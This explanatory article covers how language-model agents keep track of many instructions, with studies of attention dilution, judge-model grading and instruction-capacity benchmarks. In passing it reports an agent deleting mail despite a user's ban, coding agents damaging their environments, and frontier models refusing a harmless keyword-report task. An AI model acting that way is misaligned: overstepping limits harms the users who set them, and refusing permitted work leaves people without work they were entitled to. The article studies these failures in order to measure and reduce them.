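# How language-model agents handle many instructions and goals at once

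## What does it mean for an agent to hold several instructions at once?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a mail client or a file system, to work step by step until it finishes a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents write software, search the web and handle correspondence, and in each job they work under many instructions at once. Some instructions come from the operator, the company or person that set the agent up, and some from the user who gives it work. Some apply only to the next step, others to the whole run, and a few only if a particular thing happens.

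### A mailbox and twenty-three instructions

Suppose an assistant manages a mailbox under twenty rules from its operator, such as replying in the sender's language, keeping drafts under 150 words, and never opening an attachment from an unknown address. Its user asks it to sort the past month's mail and draft any replies that are due. She adds that it must never delete a message without her approval, and that it must tell her at once if her landlord writes, even if it is in the middle of another task.

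That makes twenty-three instructions, if an instruction is any request about what the model should do or how. Sorting the mail is the task itself. The twenty rules and the ban on deleting are constraints, because they limit how the assistant does the task. The ban is also a standing instruction, since it holds for every later step. The request about the landlord is a monitored goal, which requires action only after a certain event that may come at any step or never. Not all twenty-three instructions apply at every step. The word limit applies when the assistant drafts a reply but not when it lists a folder, so the instruction density (the number of instructions that apply to one answer) rises and falls during the run.

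All of this reaches the model as text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model produces its output one token at a time. The operator's rules are normally in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before anything the user writes. The context window is all the text the model can use when it produces the next token, and every model has a maximum size for it.

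Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, the harness, combines the instructions and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and both the input and the model's output count towards the context window's limit.

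In the mailbox, then, every message that the assistant opens becomes part of its context. If an average message takes 300 tokens, two hundred of them come to 60,000, and the sentence about deleting is perhaps a dozen. The user's wishes soon make up a tiny part of a text that consists mostly of other people's email. (Some of that email will contain requests of its own, "please delete my earlier message" for example, and those are text in the context too.)

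In Bolin's account, Codex sends each request complete, with the whole earlier prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, and does not rely on the server to remember the conversation. The server can reuse earlier computation to save time, but this does not change the model's input. So the assistant still has the ban on deleting at step 200 because the text of the ban is in the input at that step, not because it remembers the ban as a secretary would. There is no separate checklist of the twenty-three instructions unless somebody writes one. Codex gives its model a tool for updating a plan, but a plan that the model writes is more text in the same context. Outdated text can stay in the context too. When a user changes the agent's permissions halfway through, Codex usually appends a new message and leaves the old one in place.

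The context cannot grow forever, so once it passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the conversation so far. This is called compaction.

### Missing, inert or outweighed

Suppose the user comes back to find that forty messages have gone. She can see only that the assistant broke the rule, which could have happened for at least three different reasons.

The rule could be missing from the context, perhaps because compaction dropped it. Something close to this happened to a real inbox. The rule could also be inert, meaning that it is still in the context but the model would have acted the same way without it. Or it could be outweighed, meaning that it makes deletion less likely but a stronger influence pushes the other way, such as a later message from the user to clear the backlog quickly, or a habit from training of deleting things when tidying a mailbox.

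The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A missing rule has to be put back into the context. Repeating an outweighed rule may help a little, but addressing whatever outweighs it is more direct. Later sections treat the three failures separately where the evidence allows.

In principle, it is easy to check for a missing rule by reading the context. Asking the model is a close substitute. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, did this with seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a research brief with five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves, and wrote a proposal. Over the following turns, the user pressed for more ("Make it more novel", "Add one more component"). After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints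 in a side conversation that never fed back into the main one. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate, and much of the small shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose restatements hit an output length limit.

The proposals still departed from the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, the share of pressured runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly and then stretched or broke one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these departures stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. The models restated the constraints correctly in these runs, so missing text can't explain the departures.

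Kruthof makes no claim about whether the constraints were inert or outweighed. In control conversations with the same constraints and number of turns, the user wrote only "Continue" instead of making competing requests, and adherence ended about a third of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 4. This difference fits outweighed constraints better than inert ones, but it isn't proof, because proposals also grew under pressure. They had 14.6 methodological elements on average, against 9.7 in proposals from a single turn. A bigger plan has more places to exceed a budget, even if the budget had no influence on any of them.

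Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an instruction the model failed to follow had any effect. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small language models the same input under two instructions, one to do the task normally and one to pursue a clearly defined alternative. If a model gives the ordinary correct answer under the alternative instruction, the study counts the instruction as ignored. This shows clearly that the model followed a learned habit instead, but "ignored" covers both an instruction that had no effect and one that shifted the probabilities too little to change the answer. Telling these apart takes a further step, such as measuring how much the instruction changes the probability of each answer, or weakening the competing influence to see whether the model then follows the instruction.

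### Two meanings of attention

Saying that the assistant "wasn't paying attention" to the ban on deleting is fine in conversation, but it can mislead in research on language models, where "attention" has a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one.

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention in psychology as the flexible control of limited computational resources. A person concentrating on a difficult letter misses the chime of a new message because the letter is taking up most of those resources. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, attention is a calculation. At each token, a component called an attention head assigns an attention weight to every token it can draw on and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which sum to one. Many heads do this in parallel,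 each with its own weights.

Attention in transformers resembles biological attention less than the shared name suggests. Lindsay finds that it has less in common with biological attention than the attention in earlier machine-translation systems did, partly because it has no obvious top-down component that selects information according to the task. She suggests that its closest psychological parallel may be priming, in which one word affects how the next is processed. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) attributes the main difference to capacity. People must select because they can process only a little at once, whereas a transformer with enough computing power processes its whole input in parallel, so its attention weights are a way to extract relations within the text "rather than a solution to a processing limitation".

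Anthropic's essay shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It says that language models have an "attention budget" that each new token partly uses up, and compares this to limited human working memory. Attention weights do sum to one, so they are shares of a fixed total, and the essay reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. But the total is the same at any context length, and a head can still put nearly all of it on a single token. The hypothesis that thinly spread weights cause the loss of recall needs its own test. The essay also offers another possible explanation, which is that models see fewer long texts than short ones in training. This would hurt their performance on long contexts even if no budget ran out.

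A large weight on the words "never delete" does not establish that the model will comply, either. Lindsay warns that weights may not explain a model's behaviour in the way one expects. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), which studies a different kind of model on grasping tasks, compares the weight on the key words of an instruction with success at following it, but states that this comparison does not test whether shifting the weight would improve behaviour.

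### How researchers score compliance

Two different numbers go by the name of "accuracy" in this literature. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, define both. Let there be m prompts with n instructions each, and let s be 1 if the model's answer to prompt i satisfies instruction j, and 0 if not. The compliance rate is the share of individual instructions that the model follows:

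$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

Joint compliance is the share of answers that satisfy every instruction. A product replaces the inner sum, so a single 0 makes the whole answer count as 0:

$$\text{joint compliance} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

The compliance rate and joint compliance can differ widely. If the mail assistant follows each of its twenty rules 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all twenty in only about 36% of cases (0.95 to the twentieth power). In Harada and colleagues' tests, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o had a compliance rate of 0.85 and a joint compliance of 0.21 at ten instructions. The compliance rate can make an assistant look dependable even when most of its answers contain a lapse, while joint compliance counts a draft that runs five words over the limit and a deleted inbox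 as equal failures.

A program or a judge model, a second language model that evaluates the answer, assigns each 0 or 1. IFEval, a widely used test set from 2023, consists of instructions that a short script can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. Many studies use both methods. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses a program to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to check constraints on meaning and on legal or business content. It reports an agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o-mini and human annotators.

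The choice can change the result drastically. Harada and colleagues, whose test extends IFEval to as many as ten instructions per prompt, scored joint compliance both ways, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Instructions per prompt | By program | By judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

The figures in the program column match the paper's separate results for GPT-4o, so the judge appears to have graded its own model's answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) repeats the gap at ten instructions as evidence that judges inflate scores. The drop from five to ten instructions matters at least as much as that gap. Joint compliance falls by almost two thirds when scored by the program, but only by about a fifth when scored by the judge, so someone with only the judge's scores would conclude that doubling the instructions does modest harm. A likely reason for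 the leniency is that many of these instructions require counting (sentences, bullet points, words in capitals), and a model that makes counting errors while writing may well make them while grading too.

Newer models are better judges than GPT-4o, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on detailed criteria for research and coding agents and still found substantial noise in their judgments. Kruthof had two recent models judge the same runs, and GPT-5.4 scored adherence 0.535 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of GPT-5.4's own runs in which it restated its constraints and then departed from them rose from 7.9% with Opus as judge to 42.1% with GPT-5.4 as judge. Adherence fell by a similar amount under pressure with either judge, so comparisons within one judge's scores are safer than the absolute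 scores. On 486 constraint checks labelled by both human raters and the Opus-based judge, the humans found 27 violations and the judge found none.

High agreement between two graders can also mislead. Kruthof's programs, which covered 44% of the constraints, agreed with the judge 96.3% of the time, but the κ statistic, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16. When nearly every constraint passes, two graders who pass almost everything will almost always agree, even if they disagree about the rare breaches that matter.

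Checking answers with a program also has faults. The IFEval check for bullet points counts lines that start with an asterisk or a dash, so it counts a row of dashes between two paragraphs as a bullet. On a different task, answering questions about software diagrams, *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) found that rule-based scoring was too strict with answers nearly identical to the reference, while the judge sometimes accepted plainly wrong answers. Scripts also can't decide whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful.

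For agents, the difficulty grows with the length of the run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with human annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action through a long log. A judge of the mail assistant would have to do the same over two hundred steps. A program could check at least the ban on deleting more simply, by searching the log for a delete command with no approval before it.

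## How does a transformer make use of an instruction, and where can that fail?

At step 200, the mail assistant's input still contains the exact text of the ban on deleting, but about 60,000 tokens of other people's email now separate the ban from the point where the model chooses its next action. In a transformer, only attention heads carry information from one token to another, while the rest of the network processes each position separately. The ban can therefore affect the choice only through attention heads.

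### From the words of a rule to the next token

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running state at each position in the text the residual stream. Before the first layer, it holds little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the network converts the running state of the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

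Within a layer, each attention head computes two vectors from every token's running state: a key, used for matching, and a value, the content the head can pass on. It computes a third vector, the query, from the running state of the current position. The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each token so far a score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by the attention weights. A server can store the keys and values and reuse them in later requests.

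In symbols, let q be the query, k<sub>j</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> the key and value of token j, and d the number of entries in a key:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad y=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this calculation for Llama 2 models. The layer multiplies each head's output y by one more matrix and adds the results to the running state of the current position. A feed-forward network then processes that state without drawing on other positions. Because softmax is exponential, a token that scores only 3 points above another gets about twenty times its weight.

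The value that a head takes from a token contains more than the word itself. After the first layer, the running state at "delete" can include content from the "never" in front of it. The running state at later tokens can also include some of the rule's content, so a head at step 200 could get the ban from a token much closer than the rule itself.

Suppose the assistant is about to issue a delete command. For the ban to stop it, some attention heads at that position have to put enough weight on the tokens that carry the ban. If they don't, the model has failed to locate the instruction. Even when they do, the model can fail to read the instruction out, because the content of the ban mixes with content from other rules and emails, or because later layers don't use it. Both failures look the same from outside, since in each case the rule is in the context and the assistant deletes the mail anyway.

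### The dilution argument

The better-known worry, the one behind Anthropic's "attention budget", concerns locating: every added token takes a share of the weight. A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Let one instruction token score s points above n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

The table gives this weight for a margin of s = 8, together with the margin that would keep the weight at 0.75.

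| Other tokens (n) | Weight at s = 8 | Margin needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 60,000 (the mailbox) | 0.05 | 12.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |

At a fixed margin the loss is severe, but the margin needed to prevent it grows only with the logarithm of the length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 requires an extra ln 100, or about 4.6 points. How much is lost in practice therefore depends largely on the margins that real heads reach.

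In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this. They gave Gemma 2B and 7B, two small open models from Google, a code file of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest score in every attention head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. A token's lead over its typical competitors can't exceed its lead over the lowest scorer, so a margin of 8 is generous for an average head. With a margin of 5.69, the toy formula gives one token 7% of the weight at 4,000 tokens.

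But the gap varied widely around these averages, from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B. A gap of 14.78 would keep 96% of the weight on a single token among 100,000. If a few sharp heads are enough to locate an instruction, the average head doesn't tell us whether the model can find it.

Veličković and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if all scores stay between fixed limits, the weight on any one token must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. Scores do stay between such limits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, so no softmax head in such a model can remain sharp at every length. The effect appeared in a one-head network they trained to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. The head put its weight cleanly on the right item at those sizes, but the weights spread towards uniform as the set size kept doubling. The proof doesn't give a length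 at which trouble starts for a particular model. For a head with a gap of 14.78, the proof's upper limit on the weight rules nothing out until the context passes about 2.6 million tokens.

The toy formula also understates the instruction's influence in three ways. It gives the instruction a single token, whereas the ban on deleting has about a dozen. If all twelve scored 8, they would together hold 37% of the weight against the mailbox's 60,000 tokens. The formula has only one head and one layer, so it leaves out specialised heads elsewhere in the network and tokens that pass the rule's content along. It also treats the margin as fixed, although training sets it and could well set it higher for text in a system prompt. However, the formula overstates the instruction's influence by treating all the other tokens as equals. An email that reads "please delete my earlier message" may score nearly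 as high as the ban and take far more weight than a newsletter does.

### Does the weight on a system prompt really fall?

The early measurements come from models that are long outdated. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, reports that the first versions tended to stop following an opening instruction, such as "act as Oscar Wilde", after a few turns. Meta then trained a version with GAtt, a method that teaches a model to follow one instruction throughout a dialogue. That version kept larger attention activations on the system message for more of the conversation. Because the training changed both the behaviour and the activations, the comparison can't show that one caused the other.

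Li and colleagues tracked the weight more closely. In one head of LLaMA2-7B (the 11th head of the 24th layer), they added up the weights on all the tokens of the system prompt while the model held 12 conversations. The total stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If a head spread its weight evenly over a growing text, the total would fall smoothly with each new token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

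Their explanation is that text the model generates stays in the same narrow region of its internal vector space as the prompt, while the user's messages bring in new directions. In the toy formula, this would mean that the user's tokens compete harder for weight than the model's own. They claim only that falling weight and failing instructions occur together. Even that link is loose, because they measured the failing instructions in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and the weights in a single head of the 7-billion-parameter one.

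Adding up attention weights can also mislead because trained transformers often put a large share of weight on the first token or on punctuation, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A system prompt normally opens the context, so most of the weight on its tokens may be unrelated to what the prompt asks for. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that in a fully trained Pythia-160m, a small open research model, the sinks dominated the weights, and weight on the prompt was a poor guide to how fast the prompt's influence declined.

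Xiang measured that influence directly by running a model twice over the same passage, each time after a different prompt, and comparing the running states at each position. Because the passage is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as t^−α at a distance of t tokens. If attention were perfectly even, a fixed prompt's share would shrink with an α of 1. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At an α of 0.6, a tenfold increase in distance leaves about a quarter of the difference, compared with a tenth at an α of 1.

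To test whether dilution causes this decline, Xiang added a bonus to the scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grew with the length of the text, by just enough to cancel dilution if attention were spread evenly. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, it lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang applied the same bonus to an equally long stretch of later text, which lowered α only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution causes much of the decline in this network, which the studies of raw weights could not establish.

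How far this applies to an agent's rules is less certain. Most of Xiang's prompts were ordinary sentences followed by unrelated Wikipedia passages, so using the prompt would not have helped the model predict the text. The bonus made its predictions 16% worse, as measured by perplexity. The trained models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those in the main measurements had no instruction training. A smaller test did use a real instruction, to answer in French, in the system prompt of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A milder bonus on that prompt raised the share of answers that kept to French from 31% to 94%.

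Xiang also found that when small models wrote freely after a prompt, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of text 512 tokens later, with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.84 (chance is 0.5). It could no longer identify a changed detail, a paraphrase or the genre. Yet when the same passage followed prompts in different languages, the trace of the language in the running state faded at a rate comparable to that of a one-word change. The language had survived in the text itself, where every French sentence makes another French sentence more likely. This suggests that the mail assistant's rule to reply in the sender's language leaves examples of itself in the context each time the assistant follows it, while obeying the ban on deleting leaves nothing there unless the model happens to write the rule down again.

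Outsiders can usually observe only the behaviour of commercial models. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, attributes dropped prohibitions to attention dilution, but queried the 12 models through interfaces that return text and no attention weights. One of the study's controls makes this explanation harder to accept as it stands. Gamage filled the context with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, and for two models also tested slightly longer neutral descriptions. The content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the harm. In the toy formula, however, neutral tokens dilute a weight just as much as meaningful ones with the same score. Either the cloud descriptions scored higher than the neutral ones and took more weight, or their content caused the harm after the heads had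 located the rule.

### Locating an item versus reading it out

Telling those possibilities apart requires looking inside the model on the trials where it fails. Gong (2026) did this in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, using the n-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The model receives a stream of letters and has to report whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In a 2-back test, the last letter of "f, k, p, k" is a match. If the sequence is "k, f, p, k", the last letter doesn't match because the earlier k is three positions back, which makes it a lure, a repeated letter at the wrong distance.

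Gong tested 15 models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt had a one-sentence instruction, three solved examples and a test sequence of 24 letters, four of which were lures. The correct answers to earlier letters stood in the text, so a model could not build on its own mistakes. The score is d′, which measures how well someone separates matches from non-matches regardless of any general leaning towards "yes" or "no":

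$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and one that labels 81% of matches and 23% of non-matches as matches has a d′ of about 1.6. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models labeled 79% of the lures next to the target position as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches. People also do worse as N grows and mistake lures for matches.

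There are two competing explanations for the errors. In what Gong calls the precision account, the attention weights are too spread out to single out the position N back, so some of the weight falls on neighbouring positions. In the interference account, the weights are in the right place, but the letters of other items still affect the decision.

To find the important heads, Gong ran each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that the right answer flipped, and copied one head's output from the first run into the second. A head counted as important if this restored much of the first run's answer. Gong then checked where the five most important heads attended when the model missed a true match. They attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target's line on 16%, 7% and 8% of the misses at N = 2, 3 and 4 (medians across models). On 41% to 57% of misses,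 they attended to the target, but their output already favoured the wrong answer. On another 27% to 43%, their output favoured the right answer, but it was lost in later layers.

The pattern is different for lures that a model mistook for matches. In more than nine in ten of these cases, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, had more attention weight than the target. Gong argues that this happens because these heads match on content, and so put weight wherever the current letter appeared before, rather than because attention is blurred. To avoid counting the lure as a match, the model needs information about the lure's position, which the running state contained. A simple linear classifier could use that state to separate matches from lures almost perfectly (an AUC of 1.00 at N = 2, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the model's own preference between the two answers separated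 them poorly, with an AUC of 0.63.

Gong then tested two interventions. The first sharpened the three most important heads by scaling up their scores before the softmax, which raised d′ by a median of about 0.05. The second removed half of the letter-identity information from every item except the target, which raised d′ by about 0.60, with a gain in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, this second intervention reduced false alarms from a median of 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed. Removing random information of the same dimension had almost no effect on d′ (−0.03).

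The contrast between 0.05 and 0.60 slightly overstates the case, because sharpening was applied to three heads and the removal to every layer. The removal would also help under either account, since a head that attends to the wrong letter does less damage once that letter is half erased. Better evidence against the precision account is that sharpening did so little even when Gong applied it to every head. Sharper weights were best in 2 of the 30 combinations in which every head's scores were scaled together, and flatter weights were best in 19.

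The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception to the medians for misses. Its top heads put more weight elsewhere than on the target in 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. (Gong left GPT-2 Large out of the medians because its top heads put no weight on any of the relevant lines.) Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may reveal less about them. Removing distractor letters still helped Qwen2.5-14B at every N that Gong tested, and at N = 3 it raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, the largest gain in the study. This supports interference in Qwen2.5-14B too, but the results don't support the claim that its heads had located the target on most misses.

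Blurred weights limit a network with a single attention layer. Gong trained such networks from scratch, and their d′ fell as N increased. In networks with a second layer and a residual stream, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. A network that can copy the earlier letter into the current position and then compare the two performs the task well. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent the large models from succeeding. Their ordinary training on text apparently hasn't taught them to use what their attention heads retrieve.

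Gong's result matters for an agent with twenty-three instructions mainly because it shows that a model can locate an item and still misuse it. It doesn't show that locating an item stays easy in a long context. Four sequences of 24 letters with their answers come to a few hundred tokens, and with 300 competitors the toy formula at s = 8 still gives the target 91% of the weight, so there was little dilution at that length. The items were also single letters, not natural-language rules, and the newest of the models dates from 2024. To test the ban on deleting in the same way, researchers would need an open model at step 200 of a mailbox run. They would identify the attention heads whose output changes the probability of a delete command, then check how much weight those heads put on the ban in runs where the model deletes anyway.

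## How many instructions can a model follow at once?

If a model follows each instruction with probability p, and its lapses are independent, it follows all n instructions with probability p<sup>n</sup>. A mail assistant that follows each of its twenty rules 95% of the time would therefore follow all twenty only 36% of the time. With ten rules, it would follow them all 60% of the time. A model that follows each instruction 99% of the time would follow all of a hundred instructions 37% of the time.

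| Chance of following each (p) | All of 10 | All of 40 | All of 80 | All of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

None of this implies a limit on how many instructions a model can handle, because p is the same whether the model has one instruction or 500. Such a limit exists only if p falls as n grows. Testing for it requires measuring how often the model follows each instruction alone and how often it follows all of them together.

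### Do models lose more than the arithmetic predicts?

Harada and colleagues made both measurements. Their writing test, ManyIFEval, gives a model one of 216 tasks along with one to ten instructions, drawn from 15 kinds. When GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) had a single instruction, it always followed some kinds, such as adding a title, but it used a particular character the required number of times in only 62% of cases.

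Take ten kinds that one text can satisfy together. GPT-4o's rates for them alone were 0.98 for including keywords, 0.96 for repeating a keyword, 0.95 for avoiding forbidden words, 0.73 for the number of sentences, 0.95 for placeholders, 0.88 for bullet points, 0.87 for the number of words in capitals, and 1.00 each for a title, quotation marks and a ban on commas. If the instructions did not affect one another, joint compliance would be

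$$0.98\times0.96\times0.95\times0.73\times0.95\times0.88\times0.87\times1.00^3\approx 0.47$$

The measured figure at ten instructions was 0.21. This set is only an example, since the tasks used different mixes of instructions, but the choice of set can't explain the gap. Harada and colleagues name two conflicts that they kept out of their prompts (upper case against lower case, and character limits against paragraph counts). Even if we take the ten hardest kinds of instruction that avoid both conflicts, their rates multiply to 0.23, and the average mix must have been easier than that.

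In their own estimates for six models, multiplying the compliance rates for each instruction given alone produced predictions of joint compliance at ten instructions that were off by 0.34 on average. Using the rates for the same instructions when each was given with nine others reduced the error to 0.02. Failures within an answer are therefore close to independent, as the formula assumes, but models follow each instruction less reliably when it is given with others. GPT-4o's average rate fell from 0.94 for an instruction alone to 0.85 for an instruction among ten. Raising 0.94 to the tenth power predicts joint compliance of 0.54, while raising 0.85 to the tenth power predicts 0.20, close to the measured 0.21.

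The size of this drop varies by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.95 to 0.93, with a joint compliance of 0.48 at ten instructions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, went from 1.00 to 0.98 at its highest reasoning setting, with a joint compliance of 0.78.

Harada and colleagues' second test, StyleMBPP, had a different result. It adds up to six style rules to short Python problems: include the MIT License notice, indent by two spaces, describe each function, avoid certain comparisons, keep lines to 79 characters, and use variable names of at least three letters. There are only six rules, so every prompt at n = 6 has the same set. GPT-4o's compliance rates for the individual rules multiply to 0.684, and its measured rate of following all six was 0.68, about what we would expect if its compliance with each rule were independent of the others.

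Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same six rules, fell from an average of 0.96 for a single rule to a joint compliance of 0.01. Its success on the line limit dropped from 97% when that was the only rule to 2% among six. Harada and colleagues attribute this to certain instructions becoming harder as their number grows, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. Suppose that Claude's code can satisfy any of the rules except one particular pair at the same time. If the prompts draw their rules evenly, the share of prompts without that pair sets a ceiling on joint compliance:

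| Rules in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts without the pair | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint compliance | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

From two to five rules, the measured figures stay a little below the ceiling. At six rules, joint compliance is 0.01 rather than 0, so the two rules would have to clash in nearly every program. The line limit must be one of them, and the license notice may well be the other. In its usual layout, the notice has a line of 78 characters, which becomes 80 with a comment mark and a space in front. If this is right, Claude's compliance collapsed because two rules clash in practice, not because there were six rules.

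Kutomanov uses the same line limit to object more broadly that instructions about one text restrict one another even when compatible, so each new one makes the task itself harder. A falling score could mean that the model is reaching its own limit or that the remaining solutions are harder to find, and tests of this kind can't separate the two.

### From 500 keywords to several thousand

A simpler kind of instruction makes much longer lists possible. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a professional business report that included every word on a list, exactly as given. In their benchmark, IFScale, the list grows from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten. The researchers took the words from American companies' annual filings with the financial regulator, keeping the 500 that a small model was least likely to produce.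 They ran 20 models from seven providers five times at each list length and used a program to search the reports for the words. They retried when a model refused, only listed the words, or wrote a report that another model judged incoherent.

The score is the compliance rate, which would stay level if p were constant, but it fell for every model as the number of words grew. At 500 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, including 68% of them, followed by o3 with 62.8% and Grok 3 with 61.9%. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4 scored 44.6%, lower than the 52.7% of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

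Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline:

- **Threshold:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were near-perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined more steeply and varied more from run to run.
- **Linear:** GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a roughly steady rate from the start.
- **Exponential:** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell sharply within the first few dozen words, and models of this type levelled off at 7% to 15%.

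The low floor in the third group may not reflect any instruction-following, since a business report will include some business words even if no one asks for them. A "near-perfect" model that includes 99% of 150 requested words will still leave out at least one of them in about four out of five reports.

Models also missed fewer words near the top of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists, peaked at 150 to 200 words, and for most models settled between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300 words. The researchers interpret the later decline as a sign that overwhelmed models miss words equally often throughout the list. For weak models, the decline is partly arithmetic, because a model that misses 70% of the early words can't have a ratio above 1.43. But Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only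 about a third of the words in 500-word lists, so its ratio could have stayed high.

The type of error also changed. Models either omitted a word or used a variant of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Many models made both errors about equally often with short lists, but omissions dominated as the lists grew. With 500-word lists, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every variant. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors shifted toward variants.

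A model can omit a keyword without having lost track of it. When given 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so every third word would have had to be a keyword to fit them all in. Its reports also became less coherent. A longer report might have included more of the keywords even if o3 kept track of them no better.

The test's maximum of 500 words is now too low to separate leading models, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Arize first repeated the test with three of the original models, and its results were within 3 percentage points of the published ones for short lists and within about 10 at 500 words. It then tested the frontier models of spring 2026, which included all 500 words, so it enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000.

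| Model | Where it lost words | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | From about 750; nearly half missing at 2,000 | Mostly plain omissions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half missing at 5,000 | Refusals set off by combinations of words |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very few missing up to 5,000 | Reasoning used up the output budget, leaving little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% included up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000 | Refusals and half-finished reports |

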